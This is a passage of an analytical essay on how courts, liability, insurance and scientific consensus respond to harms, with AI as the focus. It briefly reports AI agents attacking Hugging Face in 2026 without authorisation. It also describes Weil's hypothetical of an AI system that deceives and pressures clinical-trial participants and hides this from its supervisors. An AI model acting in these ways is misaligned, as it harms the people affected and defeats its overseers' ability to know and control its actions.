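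A much older case counts against the theory. Polaroid sued Kodak in 1976 over its patents for instant cameras. Nine years later, Judge Rya Zobel ruled for Polaroid and ordered Kodak to leave the business, even though people had bought some 16 million Kodak cameras and would soon be unable to get film for them. Kodak did so in January 1986. But photographers could switch to Polaroid, whereas every large AI company trains on copied text, so a ruling against one would threaten them all. And since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, patent owners who win no longer get such orders almost automatically.

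Meta is the best recent test of Wilf-Townsend's argument. It was a huge company long before the states sued, yet it agreed to rules that will keep teenagers off its apps for much of the day. Those rules cost money but don't threaten the company's existence, and the same is true of Anthropic's settlement. Late rulings can still make an established company pay and change parts of its product. Wilf-Townsend's argument is much stronger for orders that would close a company or make it withdraw its main product, which are the orders a court would need against an AI system that was dangerous in itself.

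### Orders before judgment

The quickest form of interim relief is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and lasts for days or weeks. A preliminary injunction usually follows a hearing and can last until the end of the case. As in the example of the spreading fraud, an early order can keep a correction from coming too late.

The Supreme Court set out the main test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict naval exercises off California because the Navy's sonar could injure whales. The Court ruled that a plaintiff must show that she is likely to win the case, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the injunction is in the public interest. A lower court had required only a possibility of irreparable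 harm, which the Supreme Court said was too little. The Supreme Court also lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, reasoning that the need for realistic training outweighed even likely harm to the whales.

Irreparable harm is harm that a later award of money can't put right. It resembles irreversible damage but is broader in some ways. Losing the freedom to speak for a few weeks counts, even if the speaker gets it back, because nobody can price what went unsaid. Ordinary lost income usually doesn't count, since the defendant can pay it back with interest. The harm must also be likely to happen fairly soon, which makes the requirement hard to apply to rare disasters.

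In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for these decisions. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of winning a case against an AI company. Without an order, the state could suffer $10 billion of permanent damage, and an order would cost the company $1 billion. The left side is $2 billion and the right side is $0.8 billion, so the formula favours the order.

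Under *Winter*, the court would probably deny the state a preliminary injunction, because the state isn't likely to win at trial. Some appeals courts let severe harm make up for a weaker legal case, but the harm still has to be likely. A 5% chance of a catastrophe does not meet that standard, however severe the catastrophe. Many of the worst predictions about AI are of severe but unlikely harms like this.

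When there is no time to examine everything, judges can rely on written statements and documents that they wouldn't accept at trial. But the rules limit what they can order. If a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The plaintiff usually has to provide security for the losses that a mistaken order would cause. The order must describe exactly what the defendant may not do, so "make your AI safe" would be too vague. It binds only the defendant and people acting with the defendant.

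### Three AI cases

Companies and governments have asked for emergency orders in several AI disputes. The three cases below produced very different waits.

| Request | Counting from | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic against the Department of Defense, preliminary injunction | Lawsuit, 9 March 2026 | Granted 26 March | 17 |
| xAI against Minnesota, restraining order | Lawsuit, 27 July 2026 | Refused 31 July | 4 |
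| xAI against Minnesota, preliminary injunction | Lawsuit, 27 July 2026 | Refused 4 September | 39 |
| xAI against Minnesota, injunction from the appeals court | Lawsuit, 27 July 2026 | Granted 2 October | 67 |
| Florida against OpenAI, temporary injunction | Motion, 28 September 2026 | Apparently undecided on 4 December | More than 67 |

After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the government declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. It did so under two statutes, which let it keep its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic challenged one declaration in California and the other in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction and then issued a final ruling for Anthropic in August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found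 the government had unconstitutionally tried to punish the company for speaking out about public policy. The final ruling came within six months, which shows that a federal court can move quickly, at least when the main evidence is the government's own conduct and nobody has to wait for a scientific study.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration by two votes to one. Contractors therefore still have to comply with it, despite the victory in California.

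Musk's company xAI, which makes an image generator, sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to turn a real person's photograph into a fake nude. The law set penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation, and xAI argued that the law violated free speech. According to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company sued on 27 July 2026 and asked for a restraining order two days later, three days before the law was due to take effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested to him that the harm to the company was not immediate.

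Techdirt, a technology policy blog, called this reasoning odd, since a single forbidden image could cost the company half a million dollars as soon as the law took effect. It also argued that the law was too broad because it could cover people who edit pictures of themselves. Frank later refused the preliminary injunction too. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he again cited the delay, found no threat of irreparable harm, and thought the public interest strongly favoured the state.

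Then MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had put the law on hold while the case continues, after 62 days in force. If xAI loses, nobody will be able to recall the fake images people made and shared during the hold. If it wins, Minnesota will have restricted lawful speech for two months. Money can't fully repair either harm, so the legal test can't prevent irreversible damage here and can only help a judge decide who should bear the risk.

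Florida wants much more than xAI did. In its motion of 28 September, it asks a state court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and comments by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others about how fast AI is advancing. Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Florida also claims a state doesn't have to prove irreparable harm.

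The request about minors is easier to grant, because it concerns a specific group in one state and a product that already exists. A ban on developing new models would reach far beyond Florida, and the judge would have to predict what those models might do. Three days before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. The company acted faster than any court, but the pause also lets it argue that there is no emergency.

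Both companies that asked for interim relief eventually got it, at least in part, while the state trying to restrain an AI company is still waiting. Three cases prove little, and they raised different legal questions. But the legal test favours parties who can say what they will lose and when. A company facing a fine or a lost contract can do that, while a state that fears harm from a future model usually can't.

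### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further, annulling a presidential election 12 days after the first round. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who had declared no campaign spending, came first in that round on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, in which thousands of accounts had pushed his videos and helped the platform's recommendation software spread them. The court ruled on 6 December, two days before the run-off. Romanians abroad had already started voting.

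The court could move so fast because it skipped most stages of a lawsuit. The judges acted on their own initiative, without a plaintiff, discovery or witnesses, and relied mainly on the intelligence documents. They had confirmed the first-round result only four days earlier.

An election normally becomes very hard to correct once the winner takes office, and the annulment removed that deadline by requiring a new election. It also voided more than nine million votes and left Romania without a newly elected president until 18 May 2025, more than five months later. Elena Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the run-off, condemned the ruling even though it removed her opponent's lead. The Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

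The evidence also came to look weaker. Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign changed, and Romanian journalists reported that a mainstream party had paid for part of the activity described in the documents. The electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the new election. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round with about 41% of the vote before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Anger at the court may have driven some of Simion's support.

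## Can the threat of liability, and insurance, prevent harm in advance?

The threat of a lawsuit can change what a company does years before anyone files one. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it now, and if it does, the speed of the courts doesn't matter. This is the best reply to the complaint that courts are slow. The law professor Gabriel Weil relies on it in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), where he argues that AI companies respond to the liability they expect, even before a court has awarded damages.

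Delay weakens the threat of liability, but often not by much. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $100 million judgment three years away is equivalent to about $75 million today. Clarence Borel won his appeal 37 years after his first contact with asbestos. If the same judgment were 37 years away, it would be equivalent to only about $3 million today. The threat therefore works much better for harms that show up quickly than for slow diseases.

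### Negligence and strict liability

Most claims for accidental injury fall under tort law, which covers wrongs other than broken contracts. Its usual rule is negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and a $300,000 safeguard would cut the chance to 5%. The safeguard prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so it's worth buying. Under strict liability, the company buys it to save $500,000 in expected damages. Under negligence, the company buys it because a court would otherwise hold it liable for any accident. Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that both rules produce the right amount of care if courts make no mistakes and injurers can pay.

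The rules differ in who bears the remaining 5%. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so victims bear that risk and the company has no reason to sell less of the product. Under strict liability, the company pays for it. The court's task is also simpler under strict liability, because it has to measure the harm but not decide which precautions were worth taking.

This matters for AI because nobody knows yet which precautions are enough. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that after a car accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that runs the usual tests before releasing a model would probably escape liability when a criminal gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Only strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to invent better safeguards.

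American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to add frontier AI to the list. Manufacturers are also strictly liable for some defects. But Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, explains that since 1998 influential guidance for judges has favored judging faulty designs by a standard closer to negligence. A model that behaves dangerously in every copy looks more like a faulty design than a manufacturing error.

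### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identifies four things that decide whether liability or safety regulation works better.

When a company understands its product better than the government does, liability has an advantage over regulation because it lets the company choose the precautions. Weil thinks AI developers are in this position. But a company that knows more than the government may still fail to take the necessary precautions. Knight Capital stood to bear its own trading losses, which gave it at least as much reason for care as any lawsuit could, yet it left old code on its servers and lost $460 million.

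Another is whether the injurer can pay for the harm. Someone who can lose only what he owns will ignore any damage beyond that.

Liability deters harm only if the injurer also expects to be sued, but people who breathe an invisible carcinogen may never learn that they have a claim. If courts hold injurers liable with probability q, damages should equal the harm divided by q, according to Shavell's survey. A company held liable for one in four of the accidents it causes should pay four times the harm in each case it loses.

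Finally, liability is expensive to administer. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. But these costs arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to spend money checking careful companies too. For pollution that hurts millions of people a little, regulation or a tax is usually cheaper than liability.

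Some AI harms meet all four conditions. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a bereaved passenger a discount, and the airline had to honour it. The airline could check its own chatbot and easily afford the discount, and the passenger knew who had misled him. An engineered pandemic would fail at least the second condition. Similarly, Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on everyday accidents, while the state should directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he finds that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers can escape being sued or run out of money.

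### A company that can't pay

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. It could halve the risk for $100 million.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.1% risk | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss at a 0.05% risk | $500 million | $5 million |
| Gain from halving the risk | $500 million | $5 million |
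| Cost of halving the risk | $100 million | $100 million |

The company declines the precaution, even though each dollar spent would prevent five dollars of expected harm, because it is judgment-proof for almost the whole loss. A negligence rule wouldn't help much. If the company could escape all liability by taking the precaution, it would save $10 million instead of $5 million, which is still far too little to justify the expense.

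The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $200 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth much more, so the problem is less severe for them than for a start-up. But a company's market value mostly reflects expected future profits, and a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage could wipe out much of that value before any court divided up what was left.

In the extreme case, a catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the legal system, so no court is left to award damages. A company of any size would then expect to pay nothing. Its executives have some reason to be careful because they would die too, but the threat of liability gives them no further reason.

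Shavell discusses several remedies, including regulation and prison. A tax on the risk would also work in principle. The company can't pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe, but it can pay the expected harm of $1 billion in advance. Halving the risk would save it $500 million in tax, so it would spend the $100 million needed to do that. But to set the tax, somebody has to know that the risk is 0.1%.

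### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks when a smaller harm occurs. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, and they sue.

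Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that amount, or $20 million for each participant, in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. A developer that expected such awards would have to take the risk of catastrophe into account before releasing the system.

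Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures can change this rule, and that punitive damages are meant to deter people whom ordinary damages deter too little. Shavell's formula supports him, since a company that causes an uninsurable catastrophe avoids paying for most of the harm.

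The constitutional guarantee of due process is a harder obstacle, because a state legislature can't change it. The award in the example is 200 times the ordinary damages. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. In 2003 the Court said that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil acknowledges that judges are reluctant to allow high multiples, though some precedents allow them.

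Proof is also a problem, because experts disagree enormously about the risk of an AI catastrophe and a jury would have to estimate it. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he adds that juries can be inaccurate as long as they don't err consistently in one direction. That is reasonable for moderate errors. But if one jury estimates the risk at 0.2% and another at 2%, the award rises from $2 billion to $20 billion, and a company that can't pay the larger sum will ignore the part it can't pay.

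Critics also worry about over-deterrence. Shavell agrees that damages greater than the harm caused normally make companies too cautious. Weil says liability equal to the risk would hold back only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Developers don't collect all the benefits of their inventions, so liability could still deter some worthwhile projects. Weil would subsidize those projects rather than let the developers impose risks on other people.

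The proposal also depends on how often near misses happen. In the clinical trial example, $2 billion is the right award only if a deployment like this one is expected to produce a near miss. If only one in ten such deployments produces a near miss that someone can sue over, the company responsible would have to pay $20 billion for the threat of liability to match the risk. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion. At that limit, his method could cover catastrophes of up to $10 trillion if there were a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to $100 billion if there were ten.

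Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says that punitive damages should be heaviest where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but it gives the jury a second difficult estimate to make, of how much preventing one would reduce the other.

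The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind. But neither that attack nor similar incidents at other developers caused any reported damage, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Hugging Face might sue for its cleanup costs, but that is a small sum on which to base a very large punitive award. The most useful warnings may be those that hurt hardly anybody, and liability handles them badly because it starts from a victim's loss.

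### Does liability slow useful products?

R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that the threat of lawsuits deters the wrong things. A developer that doesn't know what a court will demand years from now may drop a useful product or settle a weak claim. The burden falls hardest on small companies, which can't afford lawyers as easily as large ones can. The institute, which campaigns for limited government, claims that lawyers and overhead take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on torts.

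Its example of self-driving cars is a good one. It says they are already about ten times safer than human drivers, so anything that delays them leads to more deaths. But this argues against holding machines to a stricter standard than people. If the maker of a self-driving car and an ordinary driver were liable under the same rule, the safer car would incur lower damages.

Hyperdimensional notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers all received some protection from lawsuits, and that software has mostly escaped them too. These examples don't show that the industries needed the protection to succeed. As an alternative to ordinary liability, the newsletter proposes letting AI companies and their customers divide the risks by contract, in exchange for a shield against tort claims. Unlike customers, bystanders couldn't bargain over the terms. The newsletter suggests that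 the contracts could provide for third parties, but says the system probably wouldn't cover catastrophes.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state officials may lack the expertise to set standards while safety practices are still changing, and that different states could impose different duties on the same model. This is a serious problem for Weil too, because the threat of liability deters companies only if they can predict it. He therefore wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, since judges might take years to settle them.

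### How an insurer prices a future lawsuit

An insurer collects premiums now for claims that may come years later, so it has to estimate the risk early. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk should cut the premium by $500,000, so if it costs $200,000, the company buys it now, even though any lawsuit may be years away.

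Insurance premiums reward a safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether it is there. If the insurer can't, being careful doesn't lower the company's premium, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers respond by making customers bear part of each loss or by inspecting them. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, tests models for weaknesses before it insures them and checks how the customer manages risk. Armilla won't cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications.

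Insurers also need losses to be independent. Suppose an insurer has a thousand customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year and will hardly ever see more than twenty. If all the customers use the same AI model and one fault hits them together, the insurer will probably have no claims in a given year, but it has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average annual loss is $100 million either way, but the insurer can safely rely on premiums to cover it only if the claims are independent. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes Kevin Kalinich, a specialist at the insurance broker Aon, who says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but worries about thousands of companies claiming at once.

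### Exclusions and new policies in 2025 and 2026

For some years, ordinary business policies covered many AI accidents because they didn't mention AI. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American then asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any "actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

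In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury and for harms such as defamation in advertising, and another removes cover only for the latter. The forms came just over three years after ChatGPT appeared, which is about as long as a federal lawsuit takes. Business policies usually last a year, so new wording can take up to another year to reach every customer.

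Some insurers have started selling cover made for AI. Claims Journal lists Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose policies cover problems such as a model that performs worse than promised or invents facts. Munich Re covers both companies that design models and companies that use them.

After the incidents of summer 2026, most cyber insurers clarified their policies rather than excluding AI. QBE said it treats AI as amplifying familiar risks, and that its cyber policies still cover ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. Coverage is harder to determine when an agent does damage using access its owner gave it, because there may be no intruder. Some executives said insurers were discussing narrow exclusions for decisions by such agents and for a single model's failure across many companies.

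By December, cyber and general liability policies had diverged in how they treated AI. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, says that few cyber policies exclude AI attacks like the one on Hugging Face, while general liability insurers have begun to impose blanket exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) also reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. The exclusions began spreading before the summer, so the incidents can't be the original cause.

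An exclusion returns the risk to the company, which may make it more careful about AI, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, interviews Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it and that many customers haven't noticed. Her company wants to sell insurers the data to price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but Lucas also says that most customers haven't checked.

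Most of these exclusions affect companies that use AI. A developer whose agent attacks a stranger has uncertain cover for other reasons. Stewarts says that a developer's cyber policy may not cover damage to outsiders, and that its professional cover generally requires a claim that the developer itself did something wrong. Insurers could also dispute whether thousands of agent actions were one event or many, which affects how much they owe. A developer without cover has to pay from its own assets, so a large enough harm would again leave it judgment-proof.

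### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A company that can't pay for its accidents has little reason to insure against them. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who faces a possible $100,000 judgment. If he buys full cover, he pays to insure $90,000 that he could never have lost. Compulsory insurance solves this if the insurer can see how careful he is. If it can't, compulsory cover may make him less careful, because the insurer will pay.

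Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. He again combined this with strict liability and punitive damages in a February talk announced by Harvard College (2026). A developer couldn't release a model unless it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to insure itself. The insurer would in effect license the model. This is the only version of liability that would restrain even a reckless developer before deployment.

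But an insurer has to be willing to sell the policy. With full cover for $1 trillion, the company in the table would pay about $1 billion a year and save $500 million by halving its risk. With a policy of $10 billion on top of its own $10 billion, halving the risk would save only $10 million, so it would still refuse to spend $100 million to do so. Compulsory insurance at today's limits would help with large accidents but would do little to prevent this one.

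The usual precedent is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps their liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the cap. After a large accident, the operators must also make payments to share its cost. One operator's carelessness can cost the others money, so they have a reason to watch one another. Hyperdimensional suggests that this kind of collective insurance might eventually suit catastrophic AI risks.

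Weil rejects Price-Anderson's liability cap as a model for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense if the aim is to pay victims, but that it removes the reason to prevent the worst accidents. In his view, nuclear regulators could make up for this with safety rules because engineers knew how to make plants safe, but nobody can write such rules for highly capable AI. He also blames the combination of Price-Anderson and strict regulation for almost stopping nuclear construction.

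His objection is right for a cap below what a company could pay. But bankruptcy already limits a company's losses to what it owns, so a legal cap of $10 billion would hardly change the incentives of the $10 billion company, and the insurance requirement would at least leave money for the victims. AI developers could copy the shared fund without the low cap, though they compete fiercely and might not want to show each other their safety problems.

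### Have AI developers changed what they do?

It is hard to show that the threat of liability has made an AI developer more careful, because precautions look much the same whatever the motive. In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred holding companies responsible after a catastrophe over enforcing rules beforehand. This may mean that it took liability seriously, or that it expected liability to cost less than regulation.

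Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, is better evidence. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to one of its chatbots, and his mother sued that October. AI Frontiers reports that a federal judge later let the case go ahead. In October 2025, before any trial, the company announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuit probably contributed, but regulators and parents were also pressing for changes. The announcement came 20 months after Setzer's death, so the prospect of liability hadn't led the company to adopt this safeguard before he died.

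The evidence is even weaker for catastrophes. Hyperdimensional says studies show that liability does little to make companies guard against extreme risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such risks, but it doesn't name the studies. Armilla's tests show that an insurer can set conditions for covering an AI model, but not whether any leading developer has delayed or changed a model to get cover.

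## How long does science take to agree that something is harmful?

Courts and insurers rely on scientists to find out what causes a harm, and scientists can take decades to agree. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, published a study showing that men with lung cancer had smoked much more than healthy men. The US government did not conclude that smoking causes lung cancer until 1964, 25 years later. AI companies often replace a model within a year, so even if scientists agreed in a tenth of that time, most people would have stopped using the model they studied.

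### From first signal to official adoption

People disagree about when science "knew" of a danger partly because they mean different moments. The first signal is the earliest published evidence or the first serious hypothesis that something does harm. Replication comes when independent researchers reach the same finding with other data. Consensus comes when specialists stop arguing over the claim in their research. Official adoption comes when a government, a court or an international body relies on the claim.

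Detection includes the first signal, and attribution includes replication and consensus. If a regulator waits for consensus, the response time includes the whole scientific dispute. Governments don't have to wait, but they can also act long after scientists agree. In 1991 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed coffee as a possible cause of bladder cancer. It withdrew the classification only in 2016, although two sociologists had counted coffee's harmlessness as a settled fact in 2010.

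### Dating a consensus

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted to date a scientific consensus without asking experts for their opinion. Their article *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) uses citations to do this. They assumed that scientists mostly cite papers they agree with. While a question is open, papers form clusters that mainly cite their own side. As agreement forms, these divisions account for less of the citation network's overall structure.

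The measure of division is called modularity:

modularity = share of citations within clusters − share expected by chance

Modularity is the share of citations that stay within a camp, minus the share that would do so if everyone cited papers at random. Suppose a field has two equal camps and 90% of citations stay within a camp. Random citation would keep half of them within a camp, so the modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If the share later drops to 55%, the modularity falls to 0.05. A computer finds the camps, so nobody has to read the papers or decide who is on which side. Researchers calculate the score for successive periods and adjust it for the number of papers, because the size of a network affects its score. A score that falls and then stays low is the sign of consensus, as adams and Light explain in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (2015).

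*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three patterns of scientific debate. In a spiral pattern, scientists answer one question quickly and move on to new ones. In a cyclical pattern, they keep returning to old questions. In a flat pattern, they spend their time answering irrelevant criticism from outside the field.

| Claim | Pattern | When scientists agreed | Later or earlier landmark |
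|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is changing the climate | Spiral | Early 1990s | UN climate panel's reports, 1995 and 2007 |
| Ultraviolet radiation causes cancer | Spiral | Close to agreement by 1997 | IARC report, 1997 |
| Smoking causes cancer | Cyclical | After the 1970s | US Surgeon General's report, 1964 |
| Coffee does not cause cancer | Hardly any dispute | By 2010 | IARC withdrew its warning, 2016 |
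| Vaccines cause autism | Flat | Still on the authors' list of contested claims in 2010 | The *Lancet* retracted the original 1998 paper, 2010 |

The date for climate comes from The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history of science*, which adds that research then narrowed to questions such as how clouds behave in a warmer world. For smoking, the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, blamed it for lung cancer before the citation network had settled, and the network became more divided again in the 1970s. Shwed's grant record on Grantome, a database of research grants, attributes the renewed division to scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette.

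When adams and Light applied the method to research on the children of same-sex couples, they found that modularity fell sharply from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Researchers had come to agree that these children do as well as others. Yet in 2013, during a Supreme Court hearing on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how such children fare. Judges can evidently miss a consensus that is more than a decade old. The estimated date of consensus depends on which papers the researcher counts. When adams and Light kept only papers closely linked to those cited in legal briefs and a medical association's statement, agreement appeared to come later.

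Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, object that scientists also cite papers to attack them, and that two scientists who don't cite each other may work on different topics. Treating hostile citations as negative links changed the clusters considerably, even when only a small proportion of citations were hostile. They argue that without this correction, the clusters represent specialised subfields rather than opposing camps.

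Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the clusters. They said that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones requires expert judgement, which they had designed the method to avoid. They had good reason to avoid it, since experts in a dispute like the one over smoking may have taken sides. But a falling score could still mean that subfields have merged rather than that opponents have agreed. The method is therefore better at showing roughly when a field settled down than at identifying the exact year.

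Researchers can also find hostile citations without consulting specialists on every topic. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched about four million articles for sentences that cite other work and contain signs of dispute, such as "no consensus" or "controversy" close to "studies". Two people checked a sample for each combination of phrases, and the researchers kept the 23 combinations that correctly identified disagreement at least 80% of the time. Disagreement was most common in the social sciences and humanities and least common in mathematics and computer science. These differences may partly reflect how politely people in each field write, so a lack of open disagreement in AI papers wouldn't prove that AI researchers agree.

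Citation methods also need a large body of research. adams and Light left out the years before 1977 because a handful of papers could swing the score. Research on a new AI harm would be similarly sparse for years, so a regulator could use these methods to learn how long past disputes lasted, but not whether scientists agree about a newly discovered danger.

### Smoking and the ozone layer

By 1950 independent teams in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In the British study, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had the disease with 649 other male patients. Only two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. In 1954 Doll and Hill published the first results from a study that followed tens of thousands of British doctors, which also suggested that smoking was linked to the disease.

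That January, American tobacco companies had placed a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. They did, but according to The Conversation they used biased studies to keep the debate going in scientific journals for decades. Historians call this manufactured doubt, meaning research and publicity that make a question look less settled than it is. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product".

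Smoking suited this strategy because it is easy to design a study that finds no significant effect. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so a five-year study of a few hundred smokers will find hardly any cases. According to The Conversation, fossil fuel companies had a harder task, because anyone could check the public temperature records and the physics was well established. Papers rejecting human-caused warming remained a negligible part of the literature, so the companies concentrated on persuading politicians and the public.

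Industry money prolonged the smoking dispute, but it probably wasn't the only cause. Scientists looking for a safer cigarette had to ask which parts of the smoke were dangerous and how much of them a person could tolerate. Someone who is sure that smoking kills can reasonably ask these questions, but research on them can still make a citation network look divided.

The United States acted to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, before anyone had measured any damage to it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime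 ozone above their research station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software had flagged such low readings as probable errors.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled whether chlorine or unusual weather had caused the Antarctic ozone loss, and research planes were still collecting the decisive measurements. The negotiators therefore required a review of the science at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996.

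| | Smoking and lung cancer | CFCs and the ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 1939, Müller's study | 1974, Molina and Rowland's hypothesis |
| Replicated finding | 1950, British and American studies | 1985 to 1986, ground and satellite measurements |
| Consensus | After the 1970s, judging by citations | About 1988, after the flights over Antarctica |
| Official adoption | 1964, Surgeon General's report | 1987, Montreal Protocol |

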